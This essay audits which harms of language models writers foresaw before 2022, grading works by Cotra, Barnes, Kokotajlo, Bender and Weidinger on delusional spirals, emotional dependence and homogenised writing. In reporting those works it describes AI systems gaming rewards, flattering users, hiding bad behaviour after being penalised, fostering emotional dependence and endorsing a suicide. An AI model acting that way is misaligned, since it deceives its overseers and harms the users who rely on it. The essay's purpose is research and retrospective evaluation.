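# Harms of language models that both worriers and sceptics failed to predict

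## What counts as failing to predict a harm?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Researchers and critics were writing about the harm such programs might do to people well before November 2022, when the first widely used chatbot built on one appeared. Comparing their texts with what happened later shows which harms they foresaw, how clearly they foresaw them, and which they missed. Someone described several of these harms early, so the common claim that nobody foresaw the strangest ones is worth checking against those texts.

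Three harms matter most. In a delusional spiral, a chatbot and its user build up a false belief together over a long exchange. The press calls the severe form "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of their life. Homogenisation means that many people's texts or ideas become more alike. Individual users may not notice it, because each text may well be better than what its author would have written alone.

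### From text predictor to chatbot

A language model continues a text by repeatedly estimating how probable each possible next piece is and adding a probable one. The resulting statement can be probable without being true. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, illustrates this with a model that has learned from the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may rate "Leila owns a cat" as fairly likely, whether or not she does.

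In 2021 most people who used such a model did so through somebody else's product. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), tens of thousands of developers were building on its GPT-3 model that March, and more than 300 applications used it to produce 4.5 billion words a day. Developers steered the model by giving it a few examples of the text they wanted. One product summarised customer feedback, and another searched news archives. OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live.

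Developers then began to rely on training on human feedback. In this method, people compare several answers to the same request, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with that program. Researchers had already tried this on tasks such as summarising, but OpenAI made models trained this way the default for developers using its models only in January 2022. The method makes a model much easier to use, but it also makes the model agree more where raters like to hear that they are right. The result is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

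The audience also changed on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot (a program that converses with people), to anyone with a web browser. A delusional spiral needs a long conversation with a fluent and agreeable partner, and few people could have one with GPT-3 when it ran behind a search box or a summarising tool. A forecaster in 2021 therefore had to foresee a widely available chatbot as well as the harm it could cause.

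### Three communities and a cutoff

The AI-risk community is made up of researchers and forum writers who worry mainly about catastrophe from advanced AI, such as systems that people can no longer control. The ethics community focuses mainly on bias, exclusion, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use. Sceptics held that language models were far less capable or important than their makers claimed.

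Published research supports the distinction between the first two. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 papers on AI safety, the academic name for much of what the AI-risk community does. Ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers were mostly about anticipating risks from future AI capabilities. The comparison leaves out blog posts, but the AI-risk community did much of its forecasting on blogs and forums, so an audit of forecasts has to include those too.

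The two groups also seldom write together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their vocabulary and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. Only 9.5% of the papers mixed the two vocabularies, but 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both sides somewhere in their work.

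Sceptics have no conference of their own, and many of them belong to one of the other groups. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that there are more than two camps and that they overlap; the stereotype of the ethics researcher it describes already includes a rejection of AI hype. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is both a sceptic and an ethics researcher. A TIME profile describes how she was criticising overblown promises about machine learning long before ChatGPT, and also covers her work on bias, energy use and models' poor performance in languages other than English. In a 2023 post that OODA Loop reprinted, Bender called talk of a "schism" between safety and ethics ahistorical. It is therefore safer to sort arguments than people, treating Bender's claim that a model will reproduce prejudice as a forecast from the ethics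 community and her claim that it understands nothing as a sceptic's forecast.

Only statements published by 31 December 2021 count as forecasts. A later cutoff, such as the eve of ChatGPT's release, would let in writers who had already seen evidence. In June 2022, for example, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Anyone who later warned that a chatbot could talk a person into a strange belief could point to his case, which was famous. The drawback of the earlier date is that it excludes good warnings from the spring of 2022, even if their authors had seen no more evidence than anyone had in 2021.

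### Four grades

Each text receives one of four grades for each harm. The examples in the table are invented and all concern fraud by email.

| Grade | What the text contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about the harm | "Models will soon write most business email." |
| Listed | The harm, named in passing | "Possible misuses include spam, scams and forgery." |
| Explained | How the harm comes about and whom it hurts | "Swindlers will let a model chat with thousands of pensioners at once, which no gang could afford to do by hand." |
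| Weighted | The same, with a size, date, probability or rank | "By 2025 this will cost pensioners more than card fraud does." |

The example for "absent" shows a forecast of a technology, which people easily mistake for a forecast of its harms. In OpenAI's March 2021 post, Edward Saatchi, whose company used GPT-3 to write dialogue for fictional characters, expected that everyone would one day know a "Virtual Being". This was a good forecast of companion chatbots, but the grade for emotional dependence is still "absent" because Saatchi described the product without mentioning any harm from it.

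The step from "listed" to "explained" matters most in practice. Weidinger and colleagues set out 21 risks in order to guide action. Suppose a product team has time to test for two of them. If a harm is only mentioned, the team has no reason to choose it over the other twenty and doesn't know what to test. Once the mechanism has been explained and the victims named, the team can try to reproduce the harm and talk to the people affected. A weight helps the team decide how much effort to put in. A writer who lists a hundred possible harms will also be able to point to some that occurred, simply because the list is long. A general admission of ignorance earns no credit either, because it names no harm. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, wrote candidly and correctly that they had probably missed risks that would become visible only with time.

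Both misses and false alarms need to be counted, because a writer could avoid every miss by warning of everything and every false alarm by warning of nothing. A false alarm here is a forecast harm that came later or smaller than forecast. False alarms can do harm too. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" against AI-risk research, which holds that attention to improbable catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI systems are already hurting. Whether or not that is fair to the AI-risk community, the same reasoning applies to any warning.

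False alarms are harder to grade than misses, because a warning without a date could always come true later. Some warnings also prevent the harm they predict. If developers read that models might leak private data and then fixed the leak, the forecast will look mistaken because they acted on it.

### What Arb's scoring leaves out

The nearest precedent for such an audit is a 2022 study by Arb Research, a small consultancy. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned it to find out whether people who think about the far future are any good at it. Karnofsky explained in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb gathered 475 files of non-fiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, extracted every prediction it could find involving technology, and scored them.

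A prediction scores 0 for correctness if it was plainly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was plainly right. It scores 1 for difficulty if everyone already knew it, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if the writer had no trend to go by. Multiplying the two gives a score between 0 and 10. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a telephone to study documents and read passages from books. That was right (2), and Arb rated its difficulty at 4 or above, so it scores at least 8.

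The method also works well on other predictions. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) applied it to a story of the coming years that the forum writer Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, and judged fully correct over half of the predictions due by the time of the evaluation. The method also suits writers who gave no probabilities. The Brier score, the usual measure for forecasters, is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, and Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, considered it inappropriate for predictions like Asimov's.

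But only predictions are scored, so a harm that no one mentioned leaves everyone's average unchanged. Averaging can even lower a forecaster's score for making a prediction that was nearly right. A forecaster with four correct predictions of difficulty 3 averages 6. If she adds a fifth, about people growing dependent on chatbots, and it is a near miss, it earns 1 point multiplied by a difficulty of 5, because she had no trend to go by. Her average then drops to 5.8.

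Arb did not record how confident forecasters were in their predictions, so a firm warning and an idle remark can score the same. Its categories also fit harms to people poorly. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from those about its interaction with the economy and with culture, and Karnofsky considered the cultural ones the least relevant to his question. Delusional spirals, dependence and homogenised writing all belong in the cultural category, which may also be the hardest to predict. The essay *Futurism's Track Record* concludes that futurists, like everyone else, have shown little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences of technology.

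Starting with a list of harms that happened makes it possible to record when a community failed to mention one. Each harm gets a row with a grade for each community, and a community that wrote nothing about the harm is graded "absent". A separate review that starts with the forecasts is also necessary, because a list of harms that happened contains no false alarms.

### One sentence, graded

In a passage on fraud and scams, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that people may present a model's text as their own work, "for example, to cheat on an exam". DeepMind published the paper in December 2021, just inside the cutoff. No other sentence in the passage is about students or exams. The examples that follow are software that imitates a particular person's messages and computer-generated research papers, 120 of which two publishers withdrew in 2014.

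The grade is "listed", because the authors give no reason to expect more cheating than crib sheets and paid essay-writers already made possible, and they don't say who would be harmed by it. One could argue for "explained", since a model writing what the candidate hands in is too simple a mechanism to need explaining. The same authors' discussion of scams, a few lines earlier, does qualify as "explained". They wrote that most scams at the time opened with an automated message and passed to a human once the victim replied, so a model that could keep up several rounds of conversation would pick out gullible people cheaply and cause them financial loss and distress. Neither passage is "weighted". The authors marked the whole group of risks as "anticipated", but by this they meant only that the risks had not yet been observed, and they added that the likelihood needed further analysis.

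The exam sentence would do rather well on Arb's scales. It was plainly right, and it scores 6 out of 10 if we call it speculative but on trend. But a head teacher who read it in January 2022 would have learned almost nothing about what to prepare for.

### How the audit itself could go wrong

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once one knows how something turned out, that it was easier to foresee than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told different groups different endings. He asked them to judge as if they did not know the ending, but they still tended to rate the one they had been told as more likely. Anyone who grades a 2021 text today also knows what happened next. This knowledge distorts difficulty scores most, because they depend on what seemed obvious at the time.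 Karnofsky reports that he disagreed when Arb lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's predictions, about satellites letting people do business from Tahiti or Bali, to 3. The four grades depend more narrowly on whether certain things are in the text, though deciding what counts as a mechanism still takes judgement.

The choice of harms can bias the result. Delusional spirals attract attention partly because they surprised people, and if we grade only surprising harms, we will find that forecasters failed to predict them. Karnofsky faced the opposite bias, since choosing futurists famous for being right would have made futurism look good, so he chose three men famous for their fiction. The equivalent here is to grade harms that people expected alongside those that surprised them. One clear passage from 2019 is enough to refute the claim that nobody predicted a harm, but a search that finds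 no prediction shows only that the texts the searcher read don't contain one.

People also read new meanings into old sentences. Someone who has since seen students hand in machine-written homework, essays and application letters may take the word "exam" in a sentence from 2021 to include all of these, when it meant only exams. If a sentence has both a narrow and a wide reading, we grade it on the narrow one unless the author's own examples support the wide one.

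## What did the AI-risk community forecast?

The AI-risk community worried that a powerful AI system would pursue a goal its makers never intended. It also worried that people with bad intentions would get hold of one that did exactly what they told it to. These two worries largely determined which harms its members looked for when language models arrived.

### A goal nobody intended

Ajeya Cotra explained the first worry to general readers in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a guest post on Karnofsky's blog in September 2021. Developers train neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, by scoring their attempts at a task and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the score, rather than by writing rules. Quite different networks could earn the same score, so developers can't tell from the score which one they have. Suppose they train a network on red objects of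 one shape, all labelled "thneebs", then show it an object of that shape in another colour and a red object of another shape. Most people would call the first object a thneeb, but neural networks usually choose the red one.

A sorting program that learns the wrong goal is a nuisance, but Cotra was concerned with future systems able to do advanced research or run much of the economy. Such a system might learn a goal that merely coincided with good scores in training, and it might behave well only until people could no longer stop it. Researchers call the task of getting the goals right "alignment", and they disagreed about how hard it would be. Optimists thought that AI systems might have no long-term goals at all, that developers could reward one system for reporting another's misbehaviour, and that most problems could be solved as they came up. Pessimists expected perhaps two years between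 the first systems capable of deliberate deception and systems able to decide humanity's future. Cotra leaned towards the pessimists but called her own view unstable. She said existing models already pursued unintended goals now and then, which she saw as early evidence of the problem but not yet a danger.

Five years earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had tried to discuss the same worry without invoking superintelligence, which they thought led to vague speculation. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by a badly designed machine-learning system. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If rewarded for seeing no mess, it might shut off its cameras. It can't ask the staff about every object it throws away. While experimenting, it might put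 a wet mop into an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

The passage on supervising the robot describes most of the mechanism behind sycophancy. Ideally, the designers would reward the robot according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. That would take too long, so they use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on first seeing the office. A robot trained this way may learn to make the office merely look clean. Similarly, a chatbot trained on the approval of raters who like to hear that they are right may learn to agree with them.

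Amodei and colleagues didn't apply the idea to conversation, and another passage suggests why. They wrote that systems which only give recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", unlike machines that control industrial processes. This was fair of the speech software of 2016, but a chatbot also only gives people words, so anyone who used the paper to decide where to look for accidents would have ranked chatbots near the bottom.

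### People with bad intentions

The fullest early treatment of misuse was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It argued mainly that AI could make attacks cheaper. A fraudster who sends everybody the same email reaches many people but fools few. An email tailored to its victim works better, but somebody skilled has to research the victim and write it. If software can do this work cheaply, more people can carry out such attacks, they can attack more often, and they can target victims who were not worth the effort before. The report applied the same reasoning to propaganda, hacking and drone attacks.

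"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covered only deliberate attempts to undermine someone else's security, using technology that was already available or plausible within five years. Brundage and colleagues called other threats "real, important, and urgent" but left them out, including indirect effects such as mass unemployment and harm from interactions between parties with no malicious intent. The five years ran until February 2023, just long enough to include ChatGPT's release, but the report's scope excluded harm from a company selling an agreeable chatbot to a willing customer.

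The report comes close to predicting delusional spirals in a passage on automated fraud, which says that convincing chatbots "may elicit human trust by engaging people in longer dialogues". Trust also grows over a long conversation in a delusional spiral. But in the 2018 scenario, a criminal sets up the conversation, and the victim loses a password or some money. The passage doesn't describe a chatbot that harms someone while working as its maker intended.

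OpenAI applied the same thinking to its own models. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had both worked on the misuse report, were also on the team that wrote *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The paper explained why OpenAI had released GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in four sizes, smallest first, between February and November 2019. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. The team sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources, and watched the online forums where the less skilled ones talked. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by May, and almost no sign of anyone writing the code that misuse would require.

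OpenAI also recruited four outside partners, who studied whether readers fall for machine-written disinformation, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had, and how well software could detect its output. None of them studied how talking to such a model for a long time affects a person. The report's table of beneficial uses lists chatbots under entertainment, next to games. Solaiman and colleagues did discuss one chatbot that went wrong, Microsoft's Tay, which began posting offensive messages on Twitter after users fed it offensive phrases. They concluded that designers must expect malicious users, but the report did not consider how a chatbot might influence its users.

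OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, appeared a year later, in 2020. Its discussion of social effects was mainly about misuse and bias, with a short passage on energy use. Bias was a central concern of the ethics community, and the researchers tested for it in some detail. Among other results, they found that GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one after 83% of 388 occupations. For misuse, they borrowed a method from security work, which is to identify threats and then estimate how likely and how damaging each one is. Their examples were misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and con artists' cover stories.

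The researchers reasoned carefully about attackers. They monitored forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation. After a burst of talk about GPT-2 in 2019, they found fewer experiments there and no successful deployments, so they judged that attackers of low or middling skill were not an immediate threat. They added that much more reliable models could change this, because even if only 1% of a disinformation bot's posts are gibberish, someone still has to filter them, which limits how far the operation can grow. But this method can only assess threats that someone has already listed, and the researchers' list started from activities that were harmful before language models existed.

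The same habit appears in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a write-up of a discussion about GPT-3. Its open questions included how much money and skill misuse would take compared with other ways of achieving the same end. Participants expected language models to change how people write essays, but the write-up does not mention that the essays might become more alike. All the documents from 2016 to February 2021 described so far get the grade "absent" for delusional spirals, emotional dependence and homogenised writing.

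### Cotra's sycophants

Three texts from the second half of 2021 came much closer. Cotra's was one, because of an analogy she used to explain the alignment problem. In it, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He can't check references, so he has to rely on interviews and trial periods, and he can't tell three kinds of applicant apart. "Saints" want to look after his interests, "schemers" want the company for their own purposes, and "sycophants" will do whatever makes him happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of his instructions, whatever happens later.

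The child stands for the people who train an AI system. They sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good, and training then produces a system that pursues approval. Cotra published this four months before OpenAI made models trained on human feedback its default. She also saw that the fault might be hard to remove, because marking down bad behaviour after discovering it may only teach the system to hide it better.

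In one of Cotra's examples, a system that gives financial advice puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful. Another system, rewarded for developing vaccines quickly, secretly releases germs that it already knows how to treat. A third writes news, and fabricates outrageous stories and video evidence because they attract many readers. None of the victims is someone talking to a chatbot. In her analogy, the child grows up to find himself penniless and powerless, but Cotra treated the loss as financial and did not ask how years of flattery would affect him.

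The grade is "absent" for all three harms. Cotra's own examples concern fraud, disease and fake news, so they don't support reading her general warning about systems that seek approval as a forecast of chatbots that agree with deluded users. She does deserve credit for the mechanism, and a reader who applied it to chatbots could have worked out the rest.

### Barnes's companion bots

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, applied a similar mechanism to chatbots in *Risks from AI persuasion* (December 2021), a forum post that drew heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman. She argued that persuasive systems could arise even if nobody set out to build them. Companies might simply train their models to produce whatever customers rate highly, and the resulting systems would "tell people what they want to hear" and confirm their misconceptions.

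In the scenario Barnes called central, the process is well under way within five years. Assistants get their best ratings on controversial subjects when they argue well for what the user already thinks and present the other side weakly, so they learn to do it more. Five years later, people find it fairly obvious that their assistants do this, but nobody makes a real effort to stop it. Barnes advised AI companies not to fine-tune their models on naive customer feedback, which was advice a product team could have acted on immediately.

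She also defined a "companion bot" precisely enough to test. An AI character designed for a particular person counts as one if, after some months of the person talking to it as much as they like, there is about a 50% chance that they have formed an emotional bond with it and want to continue. It must also influence their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it must be able to choose those opinions.

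Barnes gave a 30% probability that companion bots would become feasible, given about $100 million of effort, at least a year before AI systems could make long-term strategic plans. Once AI systems could make such plans, she thought, they would be the greater concern. The 30% is not the probability that companion bots will exist or that they will hurt people. She described her numbers as "very made-up".

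Some of Barnes's evidence came from products already on sale. Replika, a companion app built partly on language models, made its users feel guilty and borrowed techniques from games to keep them coming back. Some users seemed to think their companion was sentient, and advised others to close the app when not using it because their Replika had told them it suffered when left alone. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario for the next five years, nearly all teenagers try a romantic chatbot, and 30% of young single people talk to one regularly. Companies in the scenario study how to keep people attached, since advertisers pay them to have the companions promote products. The public is vaguely aware that chatbots in China are worse, "deliberately creating emotional dependency", and does nothing about it.

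Barnes's forecast of emotional dependence rates as "explained" because she described the commercial motive, the techniques and the people most exposed. It falls short of "weighted" because she gave figures for how many people would use companions, but not for how many would be harmed.

Delusional spirals are graded "listed". Barnes described users who believed a chatbot was suffering, and her central scenario included small cults built around AI characters, with about 1% of people either giving money to one or chatting regularly with an AI that promoted it. But in most of these cases somebody has deliberately tuned the AI to win followers. She did not describe a single user and an ordinary assistant developing a false belief that neither began with. The misconceptions in her passage about feedback were mainly political and religious opinions that people already held, though one could argue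 that the passage merits "explained".

Barnes focused on how persuasive AI would affect ideologies. She argued that it would help them keep their followers and pass on their beliefs unchanged, until society settled into stable authoritarian rule or split into camps that could no longer cooperate. Either kind of society would handle dangerous technology badly. Her argument is concerned with companion bots because someone else can use them to steer a lonely person's opinions, and it treats the loneliness itself as a side issue. She estimated that the whole threat was perhaps a tenth as large as standard alignment failure, in which powerful AI pursues the wrong goal.

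She had doubts about the comparison because the two problems overlap, and suggested that about a quarter of alignment-failure scenarios might include large-scale persuasion. She also suspected that people would exaggerate the danger of persuasion, as she thought they had with social media. Her ranking implied that readers who wanted to reduce the largest risks should put most of their effort elsewhere. It doesn't mean she thought persuasion trivial, because a tenth of a catastrophe that might end civilisation is still a great deal.

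### Kokotajlo's year 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), which the 2025 evaluation later scored, is a year-by-year story of the future. He expected the real world to depart from it quickly. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots by 2026. They mostly want practical help, such as deciding whether to wear shorts or checking whether a cover letter sounds professional. Most also chat for fun now and then, and many begin to treat chatbots as friends.

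Users ask chatbots about their feelings millions of times a day, and the chatbots learn to answer "in whatever way gets positively reinforced". A chatbot that denies having feelings is boring, and many people don't believe it, so chatbots start to talk about pain, pleasure and injustice instead. Excerpts from these conversations spread online and prompt more users to ask the same questions. Some companies try to suppress such talk, but users get round the restrictions, for example by asking what feelings the chatbot would have if it had any.

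Kokotajlo gave a good account of how users' preferences could shape what a chatbot tells them about itself, but he used it to raise questions about AI, such as whether chatbots have feelings and whether they are being honest. He wrote only one sentence about the people who believe them, in the chapter for 2024. By then the public has a stereotype of a "naive basement-dweller" whose only friend is a chatbot and who thinks it is conscious. Kokotajlo added that the stereotype has some basis in reality, but he used it to explain why enthusiasm for chatbots fades. That sentence is enough to count emotional dependence as "listed" and, a little generously, delusional spirals too.

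The same chapter contains a forecast about engagement that is more relevant to these harms. In it, developers train a model to make conversations last longer, and it begins "blatantly stalling". They notice, feel silly and change what they reward. Kokotajlo expected failures of this kind to be obvious and quickly corrected. But a chatbot can also lengthen a conversation by being pleasant to talk to, and then neither the user nor the developer is likely to notice a problem.

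Both forum posts are rated "absent" on homogenised writing, though Kokotajlo's came closer to predicting it. He expected small companies to build on the models of firms like Google because making their own would be too expensive, and to adopt Google's political slant as a result. He thought people's opinions would then converge within a few large camps. In his story, however, the slant is deliberate, and the essay doesn't mention people's writing becoming more alike because they use the same tool.

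Most of the social damage in the essay comes from propaganda, but Kokotajlo explained in a later comment that AI takes over in his unfinished chapter for 2027. He had found that chapter difficult to write, so he published the earlier years first.

### How the essay has scored

The 2025 evaluation covered 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions, all for the years 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
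|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The bottom row of the original table gives 19, 8 and 6, which is an addition error. The share of fully correct predictions fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the one before. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* puts the average correctness at 1.43 out of 2, although the yearly rows average 1.34. Asimov averaged 0.82 in Arb's study, but his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison favours Kokotajlo. The evaluator's scores for Kokotajlo are rough, because they took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

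After skimming the results, the evaluator had the impression that the technical predictions had done better than those about society. One of the worst predictions was that growth in chatbot use would slow in 2024 because most people who would enjoy chatbots were already using them. This is a serious mistake in a forecast of harm because it makes lonely believers look like a small and stable group.

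The scoring stopped at 2024, so it left out the passages about friendship and feelings, which Kokotajlo had set in 2026. He assessed those himself in an interview with Asterisk magazine, published as Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said he had expected hundreds of millions of regular users, but "it's already billions". An author may be lenient in assessing his own forecasts, but here Kokotajlo reported that he had underestimated how fast chatbots would spread.

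The evaluation and the interview differ on the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The evaluator counted it among the most impressive predictions. In the interview, Collier listed it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo did not dispute this.

He called his forecast about chatbots' feelings "partly right, partly wrong". Companies had at first flatly denied that chatbots have feelings, as he expected, and not all of them had kept doing so. But he thought he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He took no credit for foreseeing a feedback loop in which people post their chatbots' strange remarks online, the posts become training data, and later chatbots repeat them.

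Kokotajlo also talked about how a company could influence its users without anyone noticing. He compared this to ChatGPT's sycophancy, which he said left users "more addicted" through its general pattern of behaviour rather than any single sentence. Someone at OpenAI had told him they thought the product teams were basically training ChatGPT to keep its users and sell them upgrades. If this second-hand remark is accurate, the company was rewarding its model for something close to what the developers in his 2021 story had noticed and quickly fixed.

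## What did AI ethics researchers forecast?

Ethics researchers usually started from harms that people had already suffered. Weidinger and colleagues describe one of the best-known cases, a program Amazon developed to help choose job applicants. The program learned from the company's past hiring, which had favoured men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The developers stopped it from reacting to the word, but it still favoured men, and Amazon gave up the project.

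This program did harm because of its data, without being attacked or needing to be clever. The people it harmed had never chosen to use it. The community therefore asked similar questions about each new system: what is in the data, who builds the system, who gains from it and who is harmed by it? For language models, these questions led to detailed forecasts about prejudice, pollution and exclusion, but drew less attention to the person typing the messages.

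### The stochastic parrots paper

AI ethics researchers' best-known text on language models is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a survey and position paper with no new experiments. Many people heard about it from the news before they read it, because of a dispute at Google that Bender (2022) describes in lecture slides also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. The paper began as a private Twitter conversation between Bender and Timnit Gebru, who then worked at Google, and seven people eventually contributed. Google approved it for submission, but in late November 2020 it asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru objected. By Bender's account, Google fired her on 2 December and fired Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, the following February.

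The paper first discusses environmental harm. It quotes an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That was an extreme case, and a single training run of BERT, a widely used model, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues were mainly concerned with who would be harmed. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, and floods had recently affected 800,000 people in Sudan, yet companies were building ever larger models of English while nobody was building comparable ones for the languages spoken in those places, Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic.

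They then argued that a larger collection of web text is not necessarily more varied. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links from the discussion site Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Cleaning the text can narrow it further. Another large collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. That filter removes pornography, but also pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another.

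A model trained on such text will repeat the prejudices in it, and the paper describes how this harms particular people. Readers from an insulted group are hurt, and other readers absorb the stereotype and treat people worse because of it. Some of the output then ends up in the training text of later models. The paper's forecast about bias is clearly an "explained" one.

Training text also goes out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about police shootings, including earlier ones, and linked them. A model trained before then would keep repeating the older account, and frequent retraining is expensive. The paper calls this risk "value-lock". It is related to homogenisation, since many people would be reading the same dated views. But the paper's concern is whose views the model repeats, and it does not suggest that users would start to write alike,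 so the grade for homogenised writing is "absent".

### Readers who find meaning

The part of the paper most relevant to delusional spirals is its account of how people read. When we read something, we form an idea of who wrote it, what they know and what they want, and we use this to work out what the words mean. We do this out of habit, even when nobody wrote the text, so fluent output from a language model seems to come from someone who means it. Bender and colleagues called the model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without any reference to meaning. Their forecast about readers could be right even if this sceptical claim about models is wrong.

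The researchers gave three examples of misled readers. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Students could pay for machine-written term papers. Extremists could have GPT-3 write posts as a conspiracy theorist and fill a message board with them, so that a possible recruit would feel surrounded by like-minded people.

In this last example, a machine helps draw someone into a false belief, but a human recruiter runs the operation and the victim thinks other people wrote the posts. The paper doesn't describe anyone having a long conversation with a chatbot. Its conclusion comes closer, warning that applications built to "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms" and asking researchers to understand the effects before building them. This was good advice about chatbots, but it doesn't specify the extreme harms.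 The grade is "absent" for both delusional spirals and emotional dependence, with credit for half of the mechanism behind delusional spirals.

### DeepMind's 21 risks

Weidinger and 22 colleagues covered a much wider range of risks. They worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, collecting risks from news reports and from research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies. They marked the well-documented risks "observed" and the rest "anticipated", and illustrated most of them with a short invented conversation.

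| Area | Risks | Where the harm comes from | One example | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | Unjust or abusive language in the training text | Stereotypes about Muslims | Observed |
| Information hazards | 3 | Private or dangerous facts that the model has absorbed or can infer | Revealing a security flaw | Anticipated |
| Misinformation | 3 | False statements that the model rates as probable | Bad medical or legal advice | Observed |
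| Malicious uses | 4 | People who set out to do harm | Cheaper disinformation | Anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | Users who trust a chatbot too much or treat it as human | Unsafe reliance on a chatbot | Anticipated |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Wide use that benefits some groups more than others | Energy and water needed to run models | Observed |

Only one of the three interaction risks, the promotion of stereotypes, is marked "observed". Companies had given their voice assistants female voices and submissive manners, and the evidence cited is a UNESCO report and a study of five South Korean assistants. The other two risks, unsafe reliance and the exploitation of users' trust, are marked "anticipated". So the community's best evidence about conversation concerned stereotypes, a subject it already studied.

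According to the pages on misinformation, a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. This reasoning applies well beyond misinformation, so improving a product can make it more harmful, which is easy to miss if you look for harm only in the product's mistakes.

The same pages describe a test in which medical practitioners presented a chatbot based on GPT-3 with a fictitious patient. When asked whether the patient should commit suicide, the chatbot answered that it thought so. Weidinger and colleagues used this as an example of bad medical information, but it could also be an early example of a chatbot going along with a vulnerable person. A developer who sees it that way will check how the chatbot responds when a distressed person proposes other things, such as giving up medication or cutting off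 the family, rather than only trying to make its medical answers more accurate.

Researchers had already described chatbots that agree too readily. In a 2021 survey of safety problems in conversational AI, Dinan and colleagues distinguished a chatbot that introduces something harmful (the "instigator effect") from one that agrees when the user introduces it (the "yea-sayer effect"). Weidinger and colleagues applied the distinction to stereotypes, where a chatbot agrees with a user's sexist remark. But a chatbot can just as easily agree with a user's paranoid belief, such as that the neighbours are spying on them.

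Elsewhere they observed that a model's false statements can make people surer of an unsubstantiated opinion they already hold. They expected this to cause political polarisation. Together, the two passages describe a good part of a delusional spiral, but they are in different chapters, and neither describes the user and the chatbot building on each other's statements over a long exchange. I therefore think it is fairer to say that they listed this harm than that they explained it.

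### Therapy, or a friend

In the invented conversation about unsafe reliance, a user who feels anxious and sad asks for therapy, "Or a friend!" The chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist and asks when the user feels anxious.

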